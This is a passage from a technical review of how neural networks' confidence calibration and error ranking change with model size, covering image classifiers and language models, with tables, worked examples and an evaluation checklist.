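AUROC falls because the large model gives most of its errors the same confidence as its right answers. The small model's 65 right and 35 wrong answers form 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,350 of these pairs, and 825 are tied. The large model's 86 right and 14 wrong answers form 1,204 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in only 492 of them, and 680 are tied.

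Yet the large model has a lower selective risk at every coverage. Its risk is 8.9% up to 90% coverage and 14% when it answers everything. The small model's risk is 10% up to 50% coverage and rises to 35% when it answers everything. A hospital that required 90% accuracy could let the small model handle 50% of its cases, or the large model 90%. The large model makes so few errors that its user has less need of the confidence ranking.

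Self-driving software that treated the scores as probabilities would do worse with the large model. About one in eleven answers with a confidence of 0.99 would be wrong, rather than the one in a hundred that the score implies.

Recalibration shows how much of the change is only in the model's confidence levels. Replacing confidences of 0.99 with 0.911 and 0.60 with 0.40 brings the large model's ECE on these answers to zero, but its confidence ranks the answers as poorly as before.

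### Comparing models at equal accuracy

An evaluator can remove the effect of accuracy by comparing the models on answers with the same proportion of errors. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* proposes three ways to do this. The evaluator can reweight the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other model's, keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, or have each model rate both models' answers.

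The results can differ greatly. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B was 41.4% accurate and Qwen2.5-72B was 71.7% accurate. Their stated confidence had these ECEs:

| Comparison | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own answers, unadjusted | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| 72B reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Only questions both got right or both got wrong | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Both models rate both sets of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

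The larger model looks better calibrated in the first row, worse in the second, about equal in the third and better again in the fourth. The study made 720 comparisons between models of different sizes or between reasoning modes, and the adjustment reversed the result in 265 of them. In 122 of those, the reversal held in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. Reversals were much less frequent when the two models' accuracies were within ten percentage points of each other.

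The study recommends reweighting as the default, but the reweighted calibration error differs from the error a user would experience. Suppose a small model is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6, while a large one is right 90% of the time and always gives 0.9. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the large model's answers to match the small model's 60% accuracy gives the large model an ECE of 0.30, which makes it look badly overconfident.

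Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong misjudges the same two models in the other direction. If the large model gets everything right that the small one does, 60 of every 100 questions are right for both and 10 are wrong for both. Accuracy on those 70 is 86%, so the small model seems underconfident by 0.26 and the large one overconfident by only 0.04. Both adjustments select or weight answers by whether they turned out right, and that information was not available when the model gave its confidence.

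The two adjustments still help show how a model's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. If a larger model has a better overall ECE but is more confident than a smaller one on questions that both get wrong, it has a weakness that the overall ECE doesn't show. Having the models rate the same set of answers avoids selection by outcome, but it also tests how well a model judges another model's answers, not only how confident it is in its own.

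Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, applied the shared-outcome method to three models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters. Their confidence scores came from probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. On all the science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro, the Brier score improved with size, from 0.423 to 0.387 to 0.265 for probes applied to the state after the answer. Hager and colleagues then kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), so each model was 54.3% accurate. On these questions, the Brier score worsened with each increase in size.

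One study concluded that larger models may be worse calibrated on difficult questions once accuracy is equal. The evidence is weak. The models come from three different families, so they differ in more than size. The selection used to equalize accuracy raised the smallest model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.3% and lowered the largest model's from 68.0%. If confidence stayed about the same, those shifts alone would make the smallest model look less overconfident and the largest look more overconfident.

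The result also depended on the probes, which had learned from easy questions that the models almost always answered correctly. When Hager and colleagues instead trained probes on deliberately impaired copies of the models, which made more mistakes, the Brier score on the shared questions no longer worsened consistently with size. They also note that the selection favours questions that are easy enough for all three models or too hard for any of them.

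### Following the same questions from one model to the next

As with the altered DenseNet, AUROC can change even if every confidence score stays the same. In the ten answers used earlier, correcting D, the error with the highest confidence, would raise AUROC from 0.83 to 0.95, while correcting J, the error with the lowest, would reduce it to 0.67. The change in AUROC between two models therefore depends partly on which errors the better model no longer makes.

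*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of how language models assess their own answers, warns that AUROC mixes a model's ability at the task with the quality of its confidence. The two may not be fully separable. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that ability at the task determines how much information is available for judging confidence. For example, a model that guesses blindly has no information for telling its correct guesses from its wrong ones.

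An evaluator who has both models' answers to the same questions can see directly what changed. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 language models up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. For each pair of an earlier and a later model, Cacioli took the questions the earlier one got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. The later model could correct these errors or repeat them with less confidence.

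| Earlier and later model | AUROC | Confident errors | Corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |

Cacioli attributes Gemma's improvement mainly to correcting errors. Gemma 3 stated a confidence of at least 70 on all but one of its 322 errors, and Gemma 4 corrected most of them. Gemma 4 was almost as confident in the errors that remained, and its confidence averaged 90.8 on 32 questions that only it got wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected a much smaller share of its predecessor's confident errors, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89.1 to 81.2, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring.

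We should expect the method to show some fall in confidence, because it selects questions on which the earlier model's confidence was high. But the same selection produced no fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so it probably does not explain the drop of 7.9 points. New errors, which are not selected this way, support Cacioli's reading. Opus 4.7's confidence averaged only 71.5 on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 had got right.

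Opus 4.5's confidence also fell on the errors that it corrected, from 85.7 to 77.9, almost exactly as much as on those it repeated. It seems to have become less confident on hard questions, whether or not it got them right. An equal drop on every question would change the level of confidence but not AUROC. To rule out such a uniform drop, an evaluator should also check the questions that both models got right.

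These comparisons show how to trace a change, but they are poor evidence about the effect of size. Gemma 4 31B has only about 15% more parameters than Gemma 3 27B and belongs to a later generation, so differences in training may well have mattered more.

### Measuring information, and a biased answer scorer

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a measure that adjusts for the number of errors. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence score removes:

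information share = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness).

*H* is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome, −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) for accuracy *a*. The mutual information, *I*, is how much knowing the confidence reduces this entropy on average. The ratio *I*/*H* is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if confidence fully determines it.

In the worked example, knowing the confidence score reduces the entropy for the small model from 0.934 to 0.720 bits, or by 23%. For the large model, it reduces the entropy from 0.584 to 0.487 bits, or by 17%. The large model's confidence is therefore less informative even after adjusting for its higher accuracy, which is consistent with the AUROC comparison.

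Reversing the confidence scores or applying a strictly increasing adjustment to them leaves the measure unchanged, so a model with higher confidence in its wrong answers could still get a high result. With many confidence levels, the evaluator has to group them, and a limited sample makes the result too high. Cacioli used eight groups and corrected for this upward bias by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the average result.

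Cacioli applied the measure to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence score. The automatic scorer was largely responsible for the trade-off reported in the paper's first two versions, where models that were more accurate on TriviaQA always had less informative confidence.

The scorer compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and allowed only small differences in spelling. It therefore tended to reject a correct name inside a full sentence, which penalized models that wrote longer answers. In a check against 1,200 human judgements, it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed it to accept any answer that contained an accepted one, which raised its agreement with people from 76% to 86%.

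| Model | Accuracy, first scorer | Accuracy, corrected | Information share, first scorer | Information share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and it was zero on a second set of questions. With four models, a correlation of 0.80 or more in either direction arises by chance one time in three. Cacioli withdrew the claim that accuracy and the informativeness of confidence were inversely related.

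The corrected values are not final either. In a further sample of answers from seven models, 18.4% of those the new scorer rejected were correct, and this rate still varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. The information measure ranked these four models in the same order as AUROC, so it is more an extra check than a replacement.

A more informative confidence score does not necessarily make a better system. When each model answered only the half of the TriviaQA questions on which it was most confident, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for Llama-3-8B-Base and 17.4 points for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 was still more accurate on the questions it answered, at 80.1% against 74.0%.

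*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that answer length is a particular danger because AUROC partly measures length if both the scorer's mistakes and the confidence score depend on it. Even scoring mistakes that are unrelated to confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5, by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy, though the paper treats them as noise that does not bias AUROC.

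Suppose two models each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and a scorer misjudges a random 10% of their right answers and a random 10% of their wrong ones. The measured AUROC is 0.74 for the model that is right half the time but 0.59 for the one that is right 95% of the time, because about two thirds of the more accurate model's answers that the scorer marks wrong are actually right. The more accurate model would seem much worse at ranking its answers, although both are equally good at it.

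### Other faults that look like effects of size

The first version of the *Atlas* contained an error of this kind. Its software extracted each model's stated confidence from the text and entered 50 when it found none. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that never output 50 as its confidence. With these default values included, the model's AUROC was 0.530, compared with 0.793 for the smaller GPT-oss-20B, and the paper inferred that the training recipe mattered more than scale.

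After Cacioli removed the default values and a few unreadable answers, the larger model's AUROC was 0.800. The default values account for most of the difference. The model was about equally accurate with and without a stated confidence, so roughly 65% of both its right and its wrong answers had the default value. Only 12% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer then had two stated scores. If almost all the stated scores were above 50, the other pairs would average an AUROC of 0.5, and the overall AUROC would be 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.30, or about 0.54.

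Cacioli withdrew the inference about scale. The corrected figures do not show that the larger model is better. Only 518 of its answers remain, and these are not a random sample, because the share of answers without a stated confidence ranged from 59% to 74% across subject areas.

Badly formatted answers can make a small model look better than it is. Tao and colleagues had a second model judge how confident each answer's wording sounded, and some small models had surprisingly high AUROCs by this measure. The small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any expression of confidence. The judge tended to rate such answers as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, which raised the AUROC.

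Malformed answers can raise AUROC even when confidence doesn't distinguish right from wrong among well-formed answers. Suppose a model writes 80 well-formed answers, half of them right, and the judge gives them all the same high confidence. The model also writes 20 malformed answers, two of them right, and the judge gives these the same low confidence. AUROC is 0.63, entirely because the judge scores malformed answers lower. Rejecting malformed answers is useful, but a simple format check can do that.

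Leaving out malformed answers causes a different problem, because the remaining questions may be easier and may differ between models. Shen therefore reports format failures separately. Llama-3.2-1B followed the requested format in only 27.7% of its responses, though more lenient parsing recovered a usable confidence from 71.6%. The other ten models followed the format in more than 96% of their responses.

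The order of answer options can distort accuracy and therefore calibration. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%. If such a model always stated a confidence of 0.9, its ECE would be 0.10 before the shuffle and 0.65 after. Without shuffling, a small model that tended to choose the first option could seem more accurate and better calibrated than a larger model that chose based on the question.

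Even with clean data, accurate models may make too few errors for a reliable AUROC. The large model in the worked example makes only 14, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.07. In a real test of that size, chance alone could easily produce the fall from 0.775 to 0.691. When Cacioli divided the *Atlas* into six subject areas, a model typically made only 20 errors in each subject, and 36% of the confidence intervals for AUROC were wider than 0.25. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) could not compute AUROC for one model because the model made no errors.

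### A checklist for comparing sizes

1. Give every model the same questions with shuffled answer options, and use the same kind of confidence score for each.
2. Read some of the raw output. Count missing and malformed answers separately for each model, and never replace a missing confidence with a default.
3. Have people check the answer scorer on every model, including on long answers.
4. Report accuracy, average confidence, AUROC and the number of errors, with intervals from resampling the questions.
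5. Compare the risk–coverage curves at the coverages that matter to the user.
6. Recalibrate each model on separate labelled examples and measure ECE again. A difference that disappears was a matter of confidence level.
7. Compare confidence on the questions that both models got right, both got wrong, only the larger got right and only the smaller got right.

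## What happened as image classifiers grew

Studies of image classifiers report different results on how calibration changes as networks grow. Larger networks were worse calibrated in a 2017 paper, about the same in a 2019 one, slightly worse in 2021, and either better or worse in 2023, depending on the type of network. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers trained the networks and whether they recalibrated the scores before measuring them.

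### Growing overconfidence in 2017

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* began the debate. It tested ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, of different sizes on CIFAR-100. One series added layers while keeping 64 filters (the pattern detectors that a convolutional layer applies to an image) in each layer, and the other added filters while keeping 14 layers. Larger networks made fewer errors, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was substantially higher. The paper calculated ECE from softmax scores without recalibration, grouped into 15 bins.

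The paper also compared LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet:

| Dataset and network | Error rate | ECE, original scores | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy of 55%. The ResNet's accuracy was 72%, but its average confidence was much higher. Its ECE was 0.165, which implies an average confidence of about 89% if it was overconfident in every bin.

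The proposed cause is that training minimizes the log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A network that still misclassifies many training images can lower its loss by getting more of them right. A large network eventually classifies almost all of them correctly, but even then it can lower the loss by becoming more confident. For example, raising *p* from 0.70 to 0.95 on every training image reduces the loss from 0.36 to 0.05.

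The same change hurts on new images, where the network still makes mistakes. Suppose it is right on 70% of them and its confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Even if the network gives all the remaining probability to the correct label whenever it is wrong, its loss on new images rises from 0.61 to 0.93. Accuracy stays the same, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.25. A small network that never fits its training images has less opportunity to lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

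The paper's evidence for this mechanism comes from training one 110-layer ResNet. Error and log loss on the test images both dropped when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was reduced after 250 passes through the data. Log loss then rose again as the network's probabilities got worse, even though the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

A single training run cannot show that the mechanism explains why calibration differs between model sizes, and the paper makes no causal claim. Two other design choices affected calibration. Batch normalization, which stabilizes the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, kept improving a 110-layer ResNet's calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Developers had adopted batch normalization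 and reduced weight decay in the years before 2017, so the networks of that time differed from LeNet in training as well as in size.

### Better abstention, flat calibration

Ding and colleagues varied the size of two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They reduced the depth of DenseNets from 100 layers to 10, keeping the number of filters added by each layer constant. They varied the width of WideResNets with 16 and 28 layers to get parameter counts comparable to the DenseNets'. They ranked answers by the largest softmax output to measure abstention, and applied temperature scaling before measuring calibration.

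AURC improved with size, so the larger networks made better abstaining systems. But AUPR, the precision–recall measure of how well low confidence identifies mistakes, got worse. Ding and colleagues think this happened because confident errors usually come from inherent limits on learning or from similar-looking data, so extra capacity does little to correct them. A larger network makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them have high confidence, which makes them harder to detect.

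That may be right, but the fall in AUPR is weak evidence for it, because AUPR tends to fall whenever errors become rarer. Suppose 80% of a network's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones fall below a confidence threshold. If 30% of all answers are wrong, 63% of those below the threshold are wrong. That share drops to 17% if only 5% of all answers are wrong, even though confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

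AURC has the opposite weakness, since it can improve through accuracy alone. Neither metric therefore shows whether larger networks ranked their answers better. Rabanser and Papernot later found that limited capacity can account for a substantial part of the gap between a network and a perfect ranker. But the average gap also depends on accuracy, so this finding doesn't show whether larger networks ranked better either.

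After temperature scaling, both ECE and maximum calibration error, measured with adaptive bins, stayed almost flat from the smallest networks to the largest. This is compatible with the 2017 result because that result concerned the original scores. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's ECE is more than three times LeNet's before temperature scaling but lower than LeNet's afterwards. Almost all of the ResNet's extra calibration error therefore came from its general level of confidence, which a single fitted number can correct.

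Ding and colleagues also trained U-Nets of different widths to outline structures in heart scans by labeling every point. They measured risk as 1 minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. AURC again improved with size, while calibration showed no strong trend. They disregarded AUPR here because they had trained the networks for overlap rather than for the accuracy of individual points.

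The calibration result for the scans is less informative than the one for photographs. Most of the scores were close to 1, partly because the dataset was small enough for the networks to overfit it and partly because the scans contain a lot of easy background. ECE therefore mostly measures calibration on the easy points, while a radiologist would care more about the doubtful ones.

### Newer designs and unfamiliar images

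In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether the 2017 trend still held. They evaluated 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet. For each model, they used 10,000 images to fit a temperature and 40,000 to measure ECE, with 100 bins containing equal numbers of images. The families included vision transformers (ViTs) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, and BiT, a group of ResNets pretrained on large collections of labelled images.

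All three families were accurate and well calibrated compared with earlier networks, even before recalibration. Within most families, though, the larger models had slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. The larger of two ViTs compared had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The largest BiT model, with about 37 times as many parameters as the smallest, had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.009 higher.

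Differences this small can depend on the number of bins. Among the BiT models, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models had either higher or lower ECE, depending on how many bins they used. This happens because chance variation adds less to the ECE of a more accurate model. In a bin of 400 answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2 percentage points if the true accuracy is 80%, and 1.5 points if it is 90%. Using many bins therefore favours the more accurate model. With 100 bins, this bias should have helped the larger models, so it doesn't explain why they scored slightly worse.

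More training data had no consistent effect on calibration. The smallest BiT model had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after initial training on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Training for longer had a similar effect to increasing model size. It lowered one BiT model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

Minderer and colleagues then asked whether a practitioner should prefer the more accurate model or the better calibrated one. They assumed a fixed penalty for each abstention and a larger one for each error. The largest BiT model had a lower total penalty than the smallest at abstention rates up to 70%, for every ratio of penalties they tried. The larger of the two ViTs had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate. They concluded that, with penalties of this kind, a practitioner should choose the most accurate model available.

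This is good advice for the hospital, but the comparison doesn't show how much harm miscalibration does. Two systems that abstain equally often incur the same loss from abstaining, so any difference in their total loss comes entirely from their selective risk, which doesn't depend on ECE. For the self-driving car, the better calibrated model could still be the safer choice.

On severely corrupted images, the effect of size on calibration reversed, and the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones. Minderer and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They fitted the temperatures on clean images only, as a developer would if the corruption were unexpected. Error rates and ECE both generally rose with severity, but more slowly for larger models. More accurate models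 also tended to be better calibrated on other unfamiliar images, such as drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet objects.

The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family seemed to become better calibrated as the corruption got worse. These models were underconfident on clean images, and corruption offset this because it usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Once temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, their ECE rose with corruption, as it did in the other families.

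Label smoothing probably caused the underconfidence, since EfficientNet was the only family trained with it. Minderer and colleagues trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the lowest ECE always came from a network trained with some label smoothing, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

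### Opposite trends in different families

Galil and colleagues measured AUROC as well as ECE, so their study gives more direct evidence about ranking. They tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. Across the whole set, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with ECE. Within many model families the correlation was strong, but it was positive in some and negative in others.

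The table gives rank correlations for some of the families, using the original softmax scores. A positive correlation with AUROC means that larger models ranked their answers better. A positive correlation with ECE means that they were worse calibrated. (Galil and colleagues print the ECE correlations with the opposite sign, so that positive is always good.)

| Family | Number of models | Size and AUROC | Size and ECE | Larger models had |
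|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | better ranking, worse calibration |
| ViT | 31 | 0.50 | 0.67 | better ranking, worse calibration |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | −0.94 | worse ranking, better calibration |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | −0.81 | better ranking and calibration |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | 0.47 | worse ranking and calibration |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | −0.03 | little consistent difference |

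DLA is a convolutional design that combines information from many layers, and XCiT is a variant of the vision transformer. In larger DLA networks, confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities are less accurate. The trends for XCiT are almost exactly the reverse, so studying only one family would lead to the opposite conclusions from studying only the other.

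Galil and colleagues list 43 such groups, some of which are versions of the same design with different training. Ranking and calibration both improved with size in 12 groups and both got worse in 4. In the other 27, one improved while the other got worse. These counts are only a rough guide, because most groups have fewer than ten models and some of the correlations are close to zero. A rank correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. The AUROCs of all 523 models lie within a narrow range, so even a strong correlation can reflect a small change.

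Galil and colleagues regard their results as contradicting the 2017 paper. But that paper varied the depth and width of one kind of network, while the models in the public collections also differ in training. The newer results show that the trend doesn't extend to image classifiers in general, but they don't show that the earlier measurements were wrong. Like Minderer and colleagues, Galil and colleagues found that ECE rose with size among ViTs and among BiT models.

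Across all 523 models, the correlation between AUROC and ECE was −0.44. Higher AUROC means better ranking and lower ECE means better calibration, so models that ranked their answers better also tended to be better calibrated. This relationship was stronger among the ResNets, at −0.74, but reversed among the XCiTs, at 0.76, where models with better ranking tended to have worse calibration.

The XCiT figure is expected from the table, because AUROC and ECE both fell as those models grew. Size can't explain the ResNet figure, because it correlated little with either metric in that family. Some ResNets did better than others on both metrics for another reason, and differences in training are an obvious candidate.

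### Training methods that mattered more than size

Distillation trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). It improved both AUROC and ECE more than any other training method Galil and colleagues compared. When they compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation, the distilled model almost always had the higher AUROC. Students often did better than their teachers on both metrics, so they were not simply copying good confidence scores.

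Distillation also changed the effect of size. The correlation between size and AUROC was −0.79 for XCiTs trained without distillation and 0.35 for distilled XCiTs. The correlation between size and ECE was −0.94 without distillation and almost zero with it. Both groups had the same architecture, so neither trend always follows from making an XCiT larger.

Some of the ViTs were better at ranking, calibration and abstention than every other kind of network, including networks of similar size. One reached 99% accuracy on ImageNet while classifying 47% of the images and abstaining on the rest, and 95% while classifying 80%. No other kind of network could classify more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy.

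A high AUROC did not require an especially large model or dataset. Plex L, a large modified ViT designed for reliable uncertainty estimates and trained on 4 billion images, had an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen ViTs trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 13 million images, did better, and the best reached 0.885. Two of the eighteen had only 22 million and 36 million parameters. Within the Plex series, AUROC rose with size, from 0.867 for the small version to 0.874 and 0.877 for the larger ones, but this gain was smaller than the differences between training methods.

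The architecture alone doesn't explain the success of these ViTs, because ViTs trained in other ways were unremarkable. Galil and colleagues compared seven training procedures, three of which gave excellent results, but could not determine what made those three succeed. One of the three used no additional training data, and two used no advanced image augmentation (altering the training images to add variety). All three processed 4,096 images per training step, while the others processed at most 2,048, but Galil and colleagues doubted that this could explain so large a difference.

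This is strong evidence that, across different training methods, a model's size is a poor guide to the quality of its confidence scores. It is weaker evidence about what a developer should do, except for distillation, where the comparison used matched pairs.

### Underconfidence in later networks

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident, whereas the networks of 2017 were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). The recent networks were more accurate on ImageNet but systematically underconfident.

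| Network | Accuracy | ECE, original scores | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. Hekler and colleagues see a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration. But after temperature scaling, ConvNeXt is slightly better calibrated than the ViT, so the trade-off is mostly in the overall level of confidence. The same was true of the ResNet in 2017, although its confidence was too high rather than too low.

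Underconfidence also explains why the recent networks seemed to handle unfamiliar images better. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original, their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. As with the NoisyStudent models, the recent networks' accuracy dropped, which brought it closer to their confidence scores, which had been too low.

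Recalibrating such a network on clean images can therefore worsen its calibration when the images change, because it removes the underconfidence that would have offset the loss of accuracy. At the two highest levels of corruption in ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. A developer who expects the images to change should also test the recalibrated scores on changed images.

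Results from ImageNet may not carry over to medical images either. On ImageNet, Minderer and colleagues found networks without convolutions among the best calibrated. But when Hekler and colleagues adapted the six designs to four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, the convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

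Hekler and colleagues compared generations of networks rather than sizes, so their study doesn't replace the earlier work on scale. But it confirms that the growing overconfidence reported in 2017 was specific to the networks and training methods of that time. The improvement in AURC that Ding and colleagues found is more likely to last, because larger networks within a family still usually make fewer errors.

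Confidence scores do not improve as consistently with size as accuracy does. AUROC rose with size in 25 of the 43 groups that Galil and colleagues list and fell in 18. Before temperature scaling, a larger network may be better or worse calibrated than a smaller one, but scaling removes much of the difference if the new images resemble those used to fit the temperature. A developer who replaces an image classifier with a larger one should therefore expect fewer errors, but should also fit a new temperature and measure AUROC again.

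## What happened as language models grew

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger language models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The best-known earlier study of image classifiers had found the opposite, that larger networks were more overconfident. Replacing one of the language models' answer options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

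Kadavath and colleagues also measured a model's confidence in answers it had written itself. They showed the model several of its own sampled answers to a question, asked whether one of them was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as a confidence score, which they called P(True). Accuracy was higher when they kept only the questions with P(True) above 0.5, so the score could also help decide when to abstain.

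Later studies measured calibration and ranking on the same models and found that the two often changed differently with model size. The most useful evidence comes from model families whose members were trained similarly, because comparisons between models from different companies also reflect differences in training data, training methods and release date.

### Models of one family

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, including a series of similarly trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models reasoned briefly before answering. The researchers measured confidence in each response in three ways, using its token probabilities, the confidence the model stated as a number, and a second model's rating of its wording.

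The Qwen3 models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters consistently had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the smaller ones. Scores from the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion models were often close to random guessing. The gains levelled off, and the 8-billion model was competitive with the largest. AUROC for confident wording was an exception to the improvement with size, because malformed answers inflated it in some small models, as described earlier.

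Shen found a less even pattern among eleven smaller models that stated their confidence as a number. The table shows their results on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, and their AUROC on TruthfulQA in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.544 | 0.527 |
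| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.492 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.070 | 0.531 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.533 | 0.468 |
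| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.538 | 0.519 |

Across three Gemma 3 models, ECE on ARC fell by a factor of ten from the smallest to the largest, while AUROC stayed close to 0.5. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was right 89% of the time, but its stated confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. The small differences in AUROC between the models could be due to chance. The largest model made about 137 errors on 1,271 questions, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.03.

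Gemma 3's calibration improved with size because accuracy rose while average confidence, which was already high, barely changed. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). On that basis, average confidence was 94%, 95% and 96% for the three models, while accuracy rose from 26% to 89%. After Platt scaling, the largest model's ECE is no lower than the smallest's.

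In the Qwen2.5 series, both AUROC and ECE improved from the smallest model to the largest. AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655, a difference of about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement was not steady. The 3-billion model was more accurate than the 1.5-billion one but had a slightly higher ECE because it was also more confident. The best AUROC in the series is still well below the 0.77 to 0.88 that Galil and colleagues found for image classifiers, though the tasks are very different.

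Ranking barely improved with size among the Llama models on either TruthfulQA or ARC. Among the Gemma 3 models, it improved on TruthfulQA but not on ARC. A developer therefore can't use results from one model family or one test to predict how size will affect ranking in another, even when the method of eliciting confidence stays the same.

In the *Atlas*, Cacioli found a similarly weak trend for Gemma 3 on MMLU, using a different prompt. The models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.498, 0.528, 0.505 and 0.565. This agreement suggests that the poor ranking on ARC was not due only to that test.

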